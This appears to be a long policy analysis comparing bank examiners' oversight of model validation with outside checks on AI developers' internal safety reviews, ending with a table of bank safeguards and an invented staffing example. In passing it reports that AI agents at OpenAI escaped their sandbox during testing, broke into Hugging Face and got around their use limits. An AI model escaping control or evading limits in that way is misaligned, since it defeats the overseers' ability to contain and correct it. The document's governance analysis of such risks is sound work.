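Bank executives also have a stake in the models they approve, but they know that a government examiner may later read what their validators told them. The fourth premise of the argument from four conditions is that AI developers, unlike banks, do not face this kind of outside examination.

An outsider can ask whether a review happened, whether it was competent, and whether it changed anything, and the answers may differ. JPMorgan reviewed its value-at-risk model in 2012, and the review was partly competent, but it changed very little before the bank started using the model.

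### What examiners read in a bank

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet, gave examiners step-by-step instructions for their work. The agency rescinded it in April 2026 through a bulletin also titled *Model Risk Management* (2026).

Examiners began by collecting the bank's policies, the minutes of board and committee meetings, audit reports with management's replies, and lists of unresolved problems. They read the work papers from earlier examinations and asked managers what had changed since. Then they chose what to test. The OCC told them they would seldom need every step, and they could ask the agency's economists for help.

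They checked that the bank kept an up-to-date list of its models, showing each model's owner, any limits on its use, and the dates of past and planned validation. The booklet's questionnaire prompted them to check whether managers received counts of models in use without validation, overdue validations and temporary exemptions. A bank that cannot produce these figures probably does not know how much review work it has skipped.

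Examiners also read a sample of model documentation to see whether someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked and what its weaknesses were. They read a sample of validation reports to see what the validators had covered and whether the bank barred, or at least tightly restricted, models with significant problems. They judged whether the validators had enough technical skill for the type of model, explicit authority to challenge its developers, and pay that depended on the quality of their reviews.

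An examiner could use the minutes to check whether a validator's criticism had reached anyone with the power to act on it. The OCC wanted minutes to show whether directors had debated significant issues and acted independently. Risk staff were also supposed to tell senior management and the board where they disagreed with a business unit. An examiner could therefore follow a disagreement from the validator's report to the committee that settled it. At JPMorgan, an examiner would have found the reviewers' request to automate the spreadsheets and then an approval, but no sign that anyone had automated them.

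The OCC did not insist on back-testing where it made no sense. A bank cannot count everything that a model for detecting money laundering misses, because nobody knows how much suspicious money passes through the bank. It can instead have people check a sample of the transactions that the model did not flag. If 5 of 500 such transactions are suspicious, and the model let a million through, it probably missed about 10,000. An AI developer could likewise sample the conversations that its monitors let through. An outside examiner could check that sampling without being able to build the monitors.

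### How a finding turns into an order

The OCC calls a formal finding a matter requiring attention. Its August 2026 manual, *Matters Requiring Attention*, limits each finding to a single concern. The examiner has to describe the concern, its root cause, its likely consequences, the correction the OCC expects, and management's commitment to make that correction, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

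Suppose a bank uses a mortgage model even though a validator warned that its data included no period of falling house prices. The examiner would explain why the bank was imprudent to rely on the model and how much it could lose. The root cause might be that the head of lending can overrule validators without telling anyone. Replacing the data would not be enough, because the same executive could ignore the next warning.

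Examiners close a finding once they determine that the bank has made the correction and that it works. If substantially the same problem returns within three years, they record it as a repeat.

A bank that does not correct a finding in time risks the increasingly severe measures described in the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026). The OCC usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that it typically keeps private. The usual formal measure is a cease-and-desist order, which is generally public and which a federal court can enforce. Breaking the order can lead to fines, and breaking it wilfully is a ground for putting the bank into receivership. The OCC may skip steps, but it aims for the least intervention that will get the problem fixed.

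These sanctions give a validator some influence, because an executive who would otherwise overrule the validator may hesitate if an examiner could later make the same criticism and set a deadline for fixing it.

The right to inspect a bank does not depend on the power to punish it. In the preamble to their joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC trace their findings to "visitorial powers", which are statutory rights to examine banks and demand reports from them. Examiners were already writing up matters requiring attention in 1951, long before Congress gave the agencies full enforcement powers. Federal law also requires examinations, generally every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition, but examiners do not have to look closely at model validation each time.

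### What examiners can still enforce

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's revised guidance, contains no enforceable standards, so an examiner can no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance's advice on validation. Under a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

The OCC and FDIC then narrowed what counts as endangering a bank. Under their August rule, summarized in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an unsafe or unsound practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely either to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a finding when harm is less likely,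 if they could reasonably expect it under foreseeable conditions, or when there is an actual violation of banking law.

The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

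For anything less serious, examiners can only offer a "supervisory observation". They cannot demand a plan in response, track what the bank does about it, or turn it into a finding just because the bank ignored it.

Critics of the rule told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still issue a finding when a procedural weakness was serious enough. They argued that the new standard would have allowed them to act on Silicon Valley Bank's exposure during 2022, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. Supporters of the rule complained that many findings had little to do with financial risk and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands.

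The critics have the better argument about effective challenge. Effective challenge depends largely on procedures, such as who reads a validator's report and who may overrule it, and a weakness in those procedures looks like a paperwork problem until the bank loses money. Under the new standard, an examiner at JPMorgan in January 2012 would have had to argue that copying figures by hand between spreadsheets could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. That argument might have succeeded because the positions were so large, but making it is much harder than pointing out that the bank's own reviewers had asked for a fix and nobody had made it.

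The supporters' complaint also has some merit, because managers who face a long list of warnings, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, may not know which one could destroy the bank.

In April, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) gave the Federal Reserve's examiners similar instructions. It told them not to pay excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no material risk. When a bank reports that it has corrected a problem, examiners should normally rely on its internal auditors to confirm this. They should not wait to see whether the correction lasts. If it doesn't, they should issue a new finding.

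Under the memo, examiners will also presumptively treat a serious deficiency as an observation, rather than a formal finding, if the bank identifies it itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair. This gives executives a practical reason to act on their validators' warnings.

### Who can demand an AI developer's review records

No American official has a standing right to inspect AI developers the way examiners inspect banks, but several authorities can obtain some of the records an examiner would want.

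The European Commission's AI Office has the widest powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents and information from companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. It can also evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice also agreed to give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models by the time they release the model. The code requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk processes work. The AI Office would have good grounds to ask for internal objections to a safety argument, since they help show whether the company assessed the risk properly.

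But the AI Act allows the office to check without requiring it to do so on any schedule. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to build a record. The Act's duties also depend on a model reaching the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance makes sure they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the published framework. If a company commits in its framework to having an internal group review every release, skipping that review could break the law. The penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions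 of dollars, and no official has to check whether the review happened.

Developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary can show that someone carried out an assessment, but not who disagreed with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in under this law.

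SB 53 may do more for safety reviewers through its whistleblower protections. These cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most safety reviewers. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must report the concerns and its response to its officers and directors at least every quarter. A reviewer whose objection was dropped could use this channel to bring it to the board, though the state would not normally see it.

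New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to oversee large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet examined anyone under it. Putting the office there is promising because the department already employs people who know how to inspect a company's files and follow up on what they find. But the office's announced tasks are to assess developers and publish annual reports. It could do both from public documents and companies' own disclosures, so it is unclear whether it will read objections raised inside the companies.

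The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have technical staff who can test AI models, but they need developers' agreement to access unreleased ones. Their tests are a good check on the quality of a safety argument because they can show that a claim in it is wrong. Neither body can require a company to share what its own reviewers wrote, and neither has a duty to find out.

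The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to produce documents and testimony under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company told customers that its reviewers had cleared a model when they had objected, its internal records would be central to the case. But the commission investigates whether companies have treated consumers unfairly or misled them, so it could have little to pursue if a company was honest about a poor review.

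### California's complaint against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The title page cites the state's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisances. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief" and would have to prove them in court.

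If OpenAI broke its own policies, the reviewers' records could show whether anyone pointed this out. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered California's earlier subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

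If that account is accurate, the state still lacked basic facts four months after the attack. A bank examiner would have asked for the list of unresolved problems before the examination started, and the bank would have had to hand it over. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to resist, such as protecting confidential technology or preparing for a lawsuit. Investigating only after harm gives a company more reason to resist, because by then every document may become evidence against it.

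California had another source of leverage over OpenAI's internal reviews. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025 to get its corporate restructuring approved. It requires OpenAI to have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. A state official can therefore object if the committee does not exist or stops meeting, but it is less clear whether the official could object to a weak review.

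Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by 15 other states. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that one of the subpoena's sixteen requests was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test.

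Such a list could help an investigator find the people who know whether OpenAI ignored warnings. It could also discourage written warnings, because employees who expect to be named in a state investigation may raise concerns only in conversation. The company also has a reason to avoid written objections, because one that it overruled is evidence that it knew about the danger. If a developer follows its lawyers' advice too closely, its reviews could consist mainly of conversations, which no outsider can check.

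Banks have partly solved this problem. The law keeps examination reports confidential, and a bank can give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. An examiner can therefore read a validator's harsh report without it automatically reaching the bank's opponents in court. AI developers have no such arrangement with an American supervisor, so writing the same report carries more legal risk for them.

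### Government evaluators inside the companies

Congress is considering oversight closer to bank examination. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

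Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Someone outside the company would then have to make their own decision, but only at release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who worked there every day could see whether a review happened before or after a training run, and could ask a safety reviewer in private what happened to an objection. An investigator who arrives months later with a subpoena can't easily do either.

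This would work only if the evaluators' duties included the company's review process. Otherwise, a technical evaluator could test models without ever reading the file of internal objections. Skilled evaluators would also be hard to hire, because the government would be recruiting from the same small group of people as the developers. An evaluator who mainly checked the records would need less technical skill, since someone who couldn't build a monitor could still establish from the file that nobody answered an objection about monitoring.

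Having examiners present every day does not guarantee effective challenge either, as JPMorgan's experience with continuous federal examination showed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not start for 18 months, and a developer might replace its leading model several times in that period.

### Auditors and invited reviewers

A company can have its reviewers checked without waiting for the government. Banks use internal audit, which reports to the board. Under the OCC's booklet, auditors were to check whether validations happened on time and whether anyone dealt with the problems found, and to judge whether validators had the right incentives to discover and report problems. They did not have to validate the models a second time.

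Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should adopt the same arrangement. Internal auditors, who would be independent of senior management, could identify ineffective risk practices, give the directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and act as a point of contact for whistleblowers. Schuett presented this as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

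Suppose an auditor examines 40 internal objections to a developer's last three safety arguments. The drafters answered 30 in writing and changed the argument in response to 12 of those. The other 10, a quarter of the total, have no recorded response. The board would learn this and could ask to see those objections. The auditor would not need to judge whether any objection was correct, so this work requires far less frontier expertise than the original review.

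*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers practical choices such as what the auditors cover, how often they audit, whether they are employees or contractors, and how much sensitive information they may see. These choices affect one another. An employee can more easily get access to confidential training methods, but may own shares in the company and hope for promotion. An outside firm is more independent, but may see so little that it can check only whether the paperwork exists.

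Internal audit is also weaker without an examiner. The Federal Reserve now relies on a bank's internal auditors to confirm corrections, but only if its examiners are satisfied with the auditors' work. At an AI developer, the board could shelve an audit report it disliked, and no official would question the decision.

Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. This review can establish that the internal feedback existed and that the board received it. It would not reveal a bad survey question or a misleading test, since a company can follow every step of its procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion.

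In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, made the more ambitious proposal that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

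The levels are useful because companies described as "audited" may have given their auditors very different access. An auditor who spends two weeks with documents chosen by the company can report only on those documents, while one who can search internal messages and interview any employee might discover that a reviewer withdrew an objection under pressure. But the developer would probably choose and pay its auditor, and could prefer one that asks fewer questions. A public body that approved auditors, or assigned them to companies, would reduce this problem.

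METR currently comes closest to doing this work. It has read unredacted material and published criticism of Anthropic's arguments, which suggests considerable editorial independence. But it must negotiate its access with each developer. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, left out OpenAI's planned remedies, whereas a bank could not exclude such plans from an examination.

### Which check can answer which question

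The table gives the most that each kind of outsider or auditor could plausibly establish about an internal review, as of December 2026.

| Who checks | Did a review happen? | Was it competent? | Did it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | Yes, from files and minutes | Often, with specialist help | Yes, though only material weaknesses now lead to findings |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if it demands the records | Yes, if it uses its own or outside experts | Yes, if it demands the records |
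| State attorney general or Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by subpoena or lawsuit | Only by hiring experts | Yes, usually long afterwards |
| UK and US government institutes | Only if the developer tells them | Indirectly, by testing the model | Only if the developer tells them |
| Internal auditor at an AI developer | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the board grants access |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural check | Yes | No | Partly |
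| METR or another invited reviewer | If the agreed scope allows | Yes | If the agreed scope allows |

Competence is the hardest of the three to check, because the checker needs some of the same rare skills as the reviewer. METR and the government institutes are best able to judge it, but they depend on the developer's permission. The authorities with legal power can more easily establish whether a review happened and what became of it. A better arrangement might pair an official who can demand the records with technical specialists who can understand them. The EU already has the legal means to do this, since the Commission can appoint independent experts.

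The EU can demand to see a safety reviewer's work without waiting for an accident, and American authorities can obtain it when they investigate a suspected violation. Bank supervisors, however, have a duty to examine banks regularly and a right to see validators' work when they do, although in 2026 they told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. No authority has a comparable duty to examine an AI developer's internal reviews. If the chief executive dismisses a safety reviewer's objection, the reviewer cannot count on any official reading it before the company uses the model.

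## Which bank safeguards carry over, which need changes and which fail

An AI developer can copy a bank's safeguards before any official requires them, and could start a list of its models immediately. But some bank safeguards work only because banks have records of outcomes, skilled reviewers with no stake in the verdict, or examiners who read the files. A developer that copied those safeguards could complete the paperwork but get little of the protection.

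A bank safeguard carries over unchanged if it works without any of the four conditions. If it depends on a missing condition, it needs redesign if the developer can find a substitute for that condition, or fails if there is none.

A list of models carries over easily, because compiling it requires neither research skill nor financial independence from the company. A rule that a bank must rebuild a model after too many wrong forecasts is harder to copy, because someone has to determine which forecasts were wrong.

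Passing the test means only that a safeguard could work at a developer. JPMorgan's reviewers listed the faults they found in the value-at-risk model, and that safeguard could have worked if the bank had made approval depend on their findings.

### What developers have published about their reviews

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, produced one of the clearest public records of a developer answering its reviewers. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. In the model card, OpenAI listed the outside recommendations it had implemented and those it had not adopted. The review was narrow, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

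Anthropic (2025) asked its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team to review the pilot report on sabotage risk. METR also reviewed the report, and Anthropic included both reviews with it. The company's current policy requires internal feedback on every Risk Report but does not commit the company to publishing that feedback. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before making a recommendation.

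Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let an outside group, METR, examine their most capable internal models, which the public cannot use, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

### Eleven safeguards

The table applies the test to eleven safeguards that the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended to banks in 2011. The last column gives public evidence that a developer already does something similar.

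| Safeguard | Verdict | Reasoning | Known practice at developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, including internal ones | Carries over | Keeping a list takes no track record or rare skill. It should also show who can use each model and which safeguards apply to them. | Partly. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists all Claude models by release date. |
| Documentation a stranger could follow | Carries over | Someone from another team can test a document by trying to follow it. | Partly. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, and OpenAI writes reports for its advisory group. |
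| Log of findings with written responses | Carries over | Anyone can see that an objection has no answer, whether or not the objection is right. | Partly. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card does this for outside recommendations. |
| Ranking reviews by materiality | Needs changes | Banks can rank models by the money that depends on them. Developers can ask which claims would overturn the decision if they were false. | Partly. OpenAI's framework requires more safeguards at its High and Critical levels. |
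| Limits on use and other compensating controls | Needs changes | A limit helps even if nobody can validate the model, but an AI agent may get around it. Someone has to attack the limit first. | Yes. OpenAI quarantined a model in 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. |
| Fresh review after material change | Needs changes | People with a stake in the release decide which changes are material. A list of triggers, fixed in advance, leaves them less room. | Partly. Anthropic commits to a new analysis of significantly more capable or riskier models. |
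| Benchmarking against a second model or team | Needs changes | Similar AI models may share a flaw. A team with its own methods is a better comparison. | Yes, as a pilot. Four developers took part in METR's exercise. |
| Separate reporting lines | Needs changes | Every line of management ends with someone who gains from a release. A reviewer needs a route to people outside management. | Partly. Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. |
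| Pay tied to review quality | Needs changes | Without outcomes, a manager can't tell a sound approval from a lucky one. Planted flaws offer a measure, though a reviewer's shares may outweigh any bonus. | No public example. OpenAI's September guidelines cover the leaders of a training run, not its reviewers. |
| Performance thresholds that trigger rebuilding | Fails | A developer cannot wait for a number of catastrophes before rewriting its safety argument. | No public example. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do. |
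| Record of changes caused by review | Carries over | Comparing a draft with the final version takes patience more than skill. | Partly. METR recorded how Anthropic's expected corrections changed its review. |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Fresh review, for example, needs redesign because an AI developer gains more than a bank does from deciding that a change is minor, and no examiner will check that decision. But it could count as carrying over, because a bank's validators also have to judge which changes are material.

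### Making the records useful

The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a bank's model inventory to show each model's restrictions, exceptions to policy and validation dates, along with the people responsible for it and how long it should remain valid. They also wanted it to include models under development and recently retired ones, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation.

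That breadth matters at an AI developer because a list sorted by release date can leave out models the company never releases. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its Risk Reports have to cover only the riskier internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A complete inventory would also list the versions the company considered harmless, so that a reviewer could question that judgement.

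A complete inventory of models that recorded "filters on" for each one would still have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people used the models through outside contractors, in about 133 million exchanges. For these users, a setting meant only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking replies and turned off the logging that would have shown reviewers the flagged exchanges. An inventory needs an entry for every route by which people reach a model, with the date its safeguards were last tested.

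Good documentation is hard to get because people who know a model well may not see why they should write it down. The Federal Reserve and OCC noticed this and advised banks to reward them for doing so. A developer could give each safety argument to an engineer from another team and ask for a one-page account of its main claim, its evidence and what would refute it. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell who "internal deployment" included. If the engineer finds a similar gap, the document's writers should fix it before anyone reviews the argument.

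METR's review of Anthropic's automated research section is a good model for a log of findings. METR graded each objection by severity and sent Anthropic an itemised list on 25 March 2026, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The second finished version records which objections METR dropped from the first. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March.

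A developer's own log should also record who must respond to each objection, the deadline, and whether the release can go ahead while the objection is open. Small edits can easily inflate a count of changes caused by review, so the developer should separately count the objections that altered a safeguard, a stated level of risk or a release decision.

### Redesigning the controls

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other bank agencies defined materiality by a model's exposure and purpose. Banks can often measure exposure easily, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model. At an AI developer, the number of users is a poor measure of exposure, because an internal model that a few hundred researchers use to train its successors could be more dangerous than a chatbot with millions of users.

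The structure of the safety argument is a better guide. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer who can check only one claim should therefore start with that one. The bank agencies also advise banks to watch for conditions that could make an immaterial model material. At a developer, a minor claim about network settings becomes major once an AI agent gets internet access.

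Limits on use are already common in developers' safety policies. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' policies found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI used such limits after its agents escaped in July 2026. It paused its largest planned training run and quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident. eWeek reported that the company was also tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems.

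A mortgage model exceeds a bank's limit only if a person ignores it, but OpenAI's agents got around theirs, so a developer's safety argument needs evidence that its limits will hold. Reducing the number of users or removing network access is more dependable than relying on a monitor to catch misbehaviour, because it gives the model fewer opportunities to misbehave. Extra capital, which banks use as a compensating control, fails altogether because it can neither prevent nor reverse a catastrophe.

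A bank should validate a material change before it takes effect. Anthropic's deadline is looser. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks. It could review the model privately before using it, as it did briefly with Model 2, but its policy allows weeks of use before outsiders see the reasoning. The 30 days also start only when the company decides that the risk has grown. Automatic triggers would be stricter, and could include a new training run above a certain size, a new tool, a new group of users, or any setting that turns off a safeguard. The last of these would have caught the contractor problem.

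A second team is useful mostly when it disagrees with the first, since two teams with similar training can easily overlook the same thing. Readers also need to know that they would hear about a disagreement. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the automated research section. It did not use this right and made no redactions, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. As long as developers can veto publication, readers cannot treat the published reviews as a fair sample of all reviews.

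Anthropic has taken some steps towards reporting lines that end outside management. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. According to thezvi, the trust had not used this power for the August report. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But a reviewer who thinks a safety argument is weak, without suspecting a breach, has to rely on the board or the trust reading the feedback, which normally reaches them after the decision.

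### Why error thresholds fail

A bank can decide in advance how much error it will accept from a model. If results consistently fall outside that range, it redevelops the model. AI developers also have thresholds, which are easy to confuse with a bank's error limits. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level.

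OpenAI's threshold worked, since a worrying test result led to a public warning before release. But it measured Astra's ability, not whether OpenAI's earlier safety arguments had been right. It is like a bank's rule that larger loan portfolios need stricter controls. The bank would still need a separate rule for what to do when its forecasts turn out wrong.

A developer can keep part of the bank rule by applying it to the premises of its argument. It could commit that after a single serious sandbox escape, it will rewrite every safety argument that relies on a sandbox. It could make the same commitment for arguments that rely on a filter if it finds that the filter was off. These rules take effect only after an incident, so they don't help when a false premise produces no incident before the catastrophe.

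### An invented example: six reviewers and twelve releases

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has six safety reviewers, four of whom built the safeguards under review. It makes twelve releases a year, each with a safety argument of forty claims. Properly reviewing one claim takes eight hours, so reviewing them all takes 12 × 40 × 8 = 3,840 hours a year.

After holidays, meetings and training, each of the six reviewers has about 1,500 hours a year for reviews. Only two of them did not build the safeguards, and their combined 3,000 hours are enough to review 375 of the year's 480 claims, which leaves 105 without independent review. If they take the releases in order, they run out of time during the tenth, and the last two get no independent review. The team would still look well staffed on a chart, because all six reviewers together have 9,000 hours, more than twice what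 the work requires.

Ranking the claims by materiality changes which 105 go unread, but it adds no reviewing hours. If ten claims in each release are important enough to overturn the decision, the two reviewers can cover all 120 of those claims and 255 of the 360 minor ones.

The developer then buys 1,200 hours from outside reviewers. They need twelve hours per claim because they have to learn how the company works, so they cover 100 claims. The two independent employees together spend two hours on each of those claims, answering questions and checking the result. They could have reviewed 25 claims themselves in those 200 hours, so the net gain is 75 claims.

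Finally, the developer tests its two independent employees with 24 altered claims a year. The four colleagues who built the safeguards prepare these claims, and their inside knowledge helps them do it. Reading the altered claims takes 192 hours, so the two employees review 24 fewer genuine ones.

| Arrangement | Claims with independent review | Claims without |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in order | 375 | 105, from the last three releases |
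| Most material claims first | 375 | 105, all minor |
| With outside reviewers added | 450 | 30, all minor |
| With planted flaws added | 426 | 54, all minor |

The planted flaws let the developer estimate how many genuine flaws its reviewers miss, which the other arrangements could not do, although planting them seems to make things worse. Suppose the two employees find 18 of the 24 planted flaws, or 75%, and also find 30 genuine flaws in the 326 claims they review themselves. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those claims contained about 40, and the reviewers missed 10. At the same rate, the 54 unread claims contain about 7, so more flaws would remain in the claims the two employees approved than in the ones nobody read. With only 24 planted flaws, the estimate is rough, and the reviewers could plausibly have missed anywhere from 3 to 26 genuine flaws.

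Nobody has yet checked whether the forty claims in each release together make a good case for going ahead. If both independent employees spent 20 hours on that question at every release, the work would take 480 hours and leave another 60 minor claims unread, bringing the total to 114, more than at the start. The trade would probably still be worthwhile, because one false assumption about how the safeguards fit together could matter more than dozens of minor errors.

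Two other problems remain no matter how the developer divides the hours. Someone has to rank the claims, and reviewers may never read a claim wrongly marked as minor. The outside reviews may also come too late. METR's review of the automated research section took more than seven weeks, while this developer makes a release every month.

### The dispute over borrowing

Advocates of established risk practice think AI developers are wasting time by inventing their own. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that developers' methods have evolved "in a vacuum". It accepts that no other field has all the main traits of AI risk, which changes fast, involves adversaries, takes many forms and affects society as a whole. But for each trait, it finds a field that deals with it.

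Financial firms assign each type of risk to one person, and these people meet regularly as a committee to discuss new threats. Large companies use both internal and external auditors, whose skills often complement each other. Cybersecurity specialists analyse the attacker and the defences separately, and environmental assessors weigh different kinds of harm and evidence. The commentary adds that risk management can be transparent even if the AI model is a black box.

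The table mostly supports this position. Four of the eleven safeguards carry over as they are, and six more can work with changes. A named owner for each risk would fit in the first group, since appointing one does not require a record of outcomes. The novelty of AI does not excuse a developer for lacking an inventory or a findings log.

The argument's weakness is that it considers each trait separately. Traders can manage fast-moving risks partly because they see profits and losses every day. Security teams can manage adversaries partly because attacks are frequent enough to study. Catastrophic AI risk combines speed and adversaries with almost no record of outcomes, so a method that handles one of these traits in another industry may depend on outcome data that AI developers don't have. A committee of risk owners would still work at an AI developer, but a limit based on the previous day's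 losses wouldn't.

Sceptics worry that borrowing the form of bank safeguards will make developers look safer than they are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that the company's sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance is enough, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The blogger thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic has already reworded some of its thresholds. Its threshold for novel biological weapons now considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and thezvi worries that this leaves out other routes to the same harm.

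thezvi also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers, and thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. Banks are no better at keeping to their limits. Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan each changed a model after breaching a limit.

The table supports the sceptics on thresholds. They can also point out that all four safeguards that carry over unchanged are records, which show what a developer did but not whether its safety argument is true. The one safeguard that fails is a bank's best way of discovering that its model is wrong. A developer could therefore adopt every safeguard that works, and look much like a bank, but still lack that check.

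The sceptics' case is weaker against the records, because an honest record often contains bad news. A log with ten unanswered objections should make readers less confident in the release. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but now admits to having been wrong, because the company used them to disclose alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. Rejecting bank practice would also not supply the missing outcomes. Reviewers would face the same uncertain arguments and find it harder to show that someone had ignored their objections.

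Much of the disagreement is about what readers will infer from a familiar form, which a developer can partly control. The company in the invented example could truthfully announce that independent reviewers had examined 426 of its 480 claims, or 89%. Most people would take this to mean that nearly nine-tenths of the argument was sound. If the company also published the 75% detection rate, readers would know that the reviewers had missed a quarter of the mistakes it had planted.
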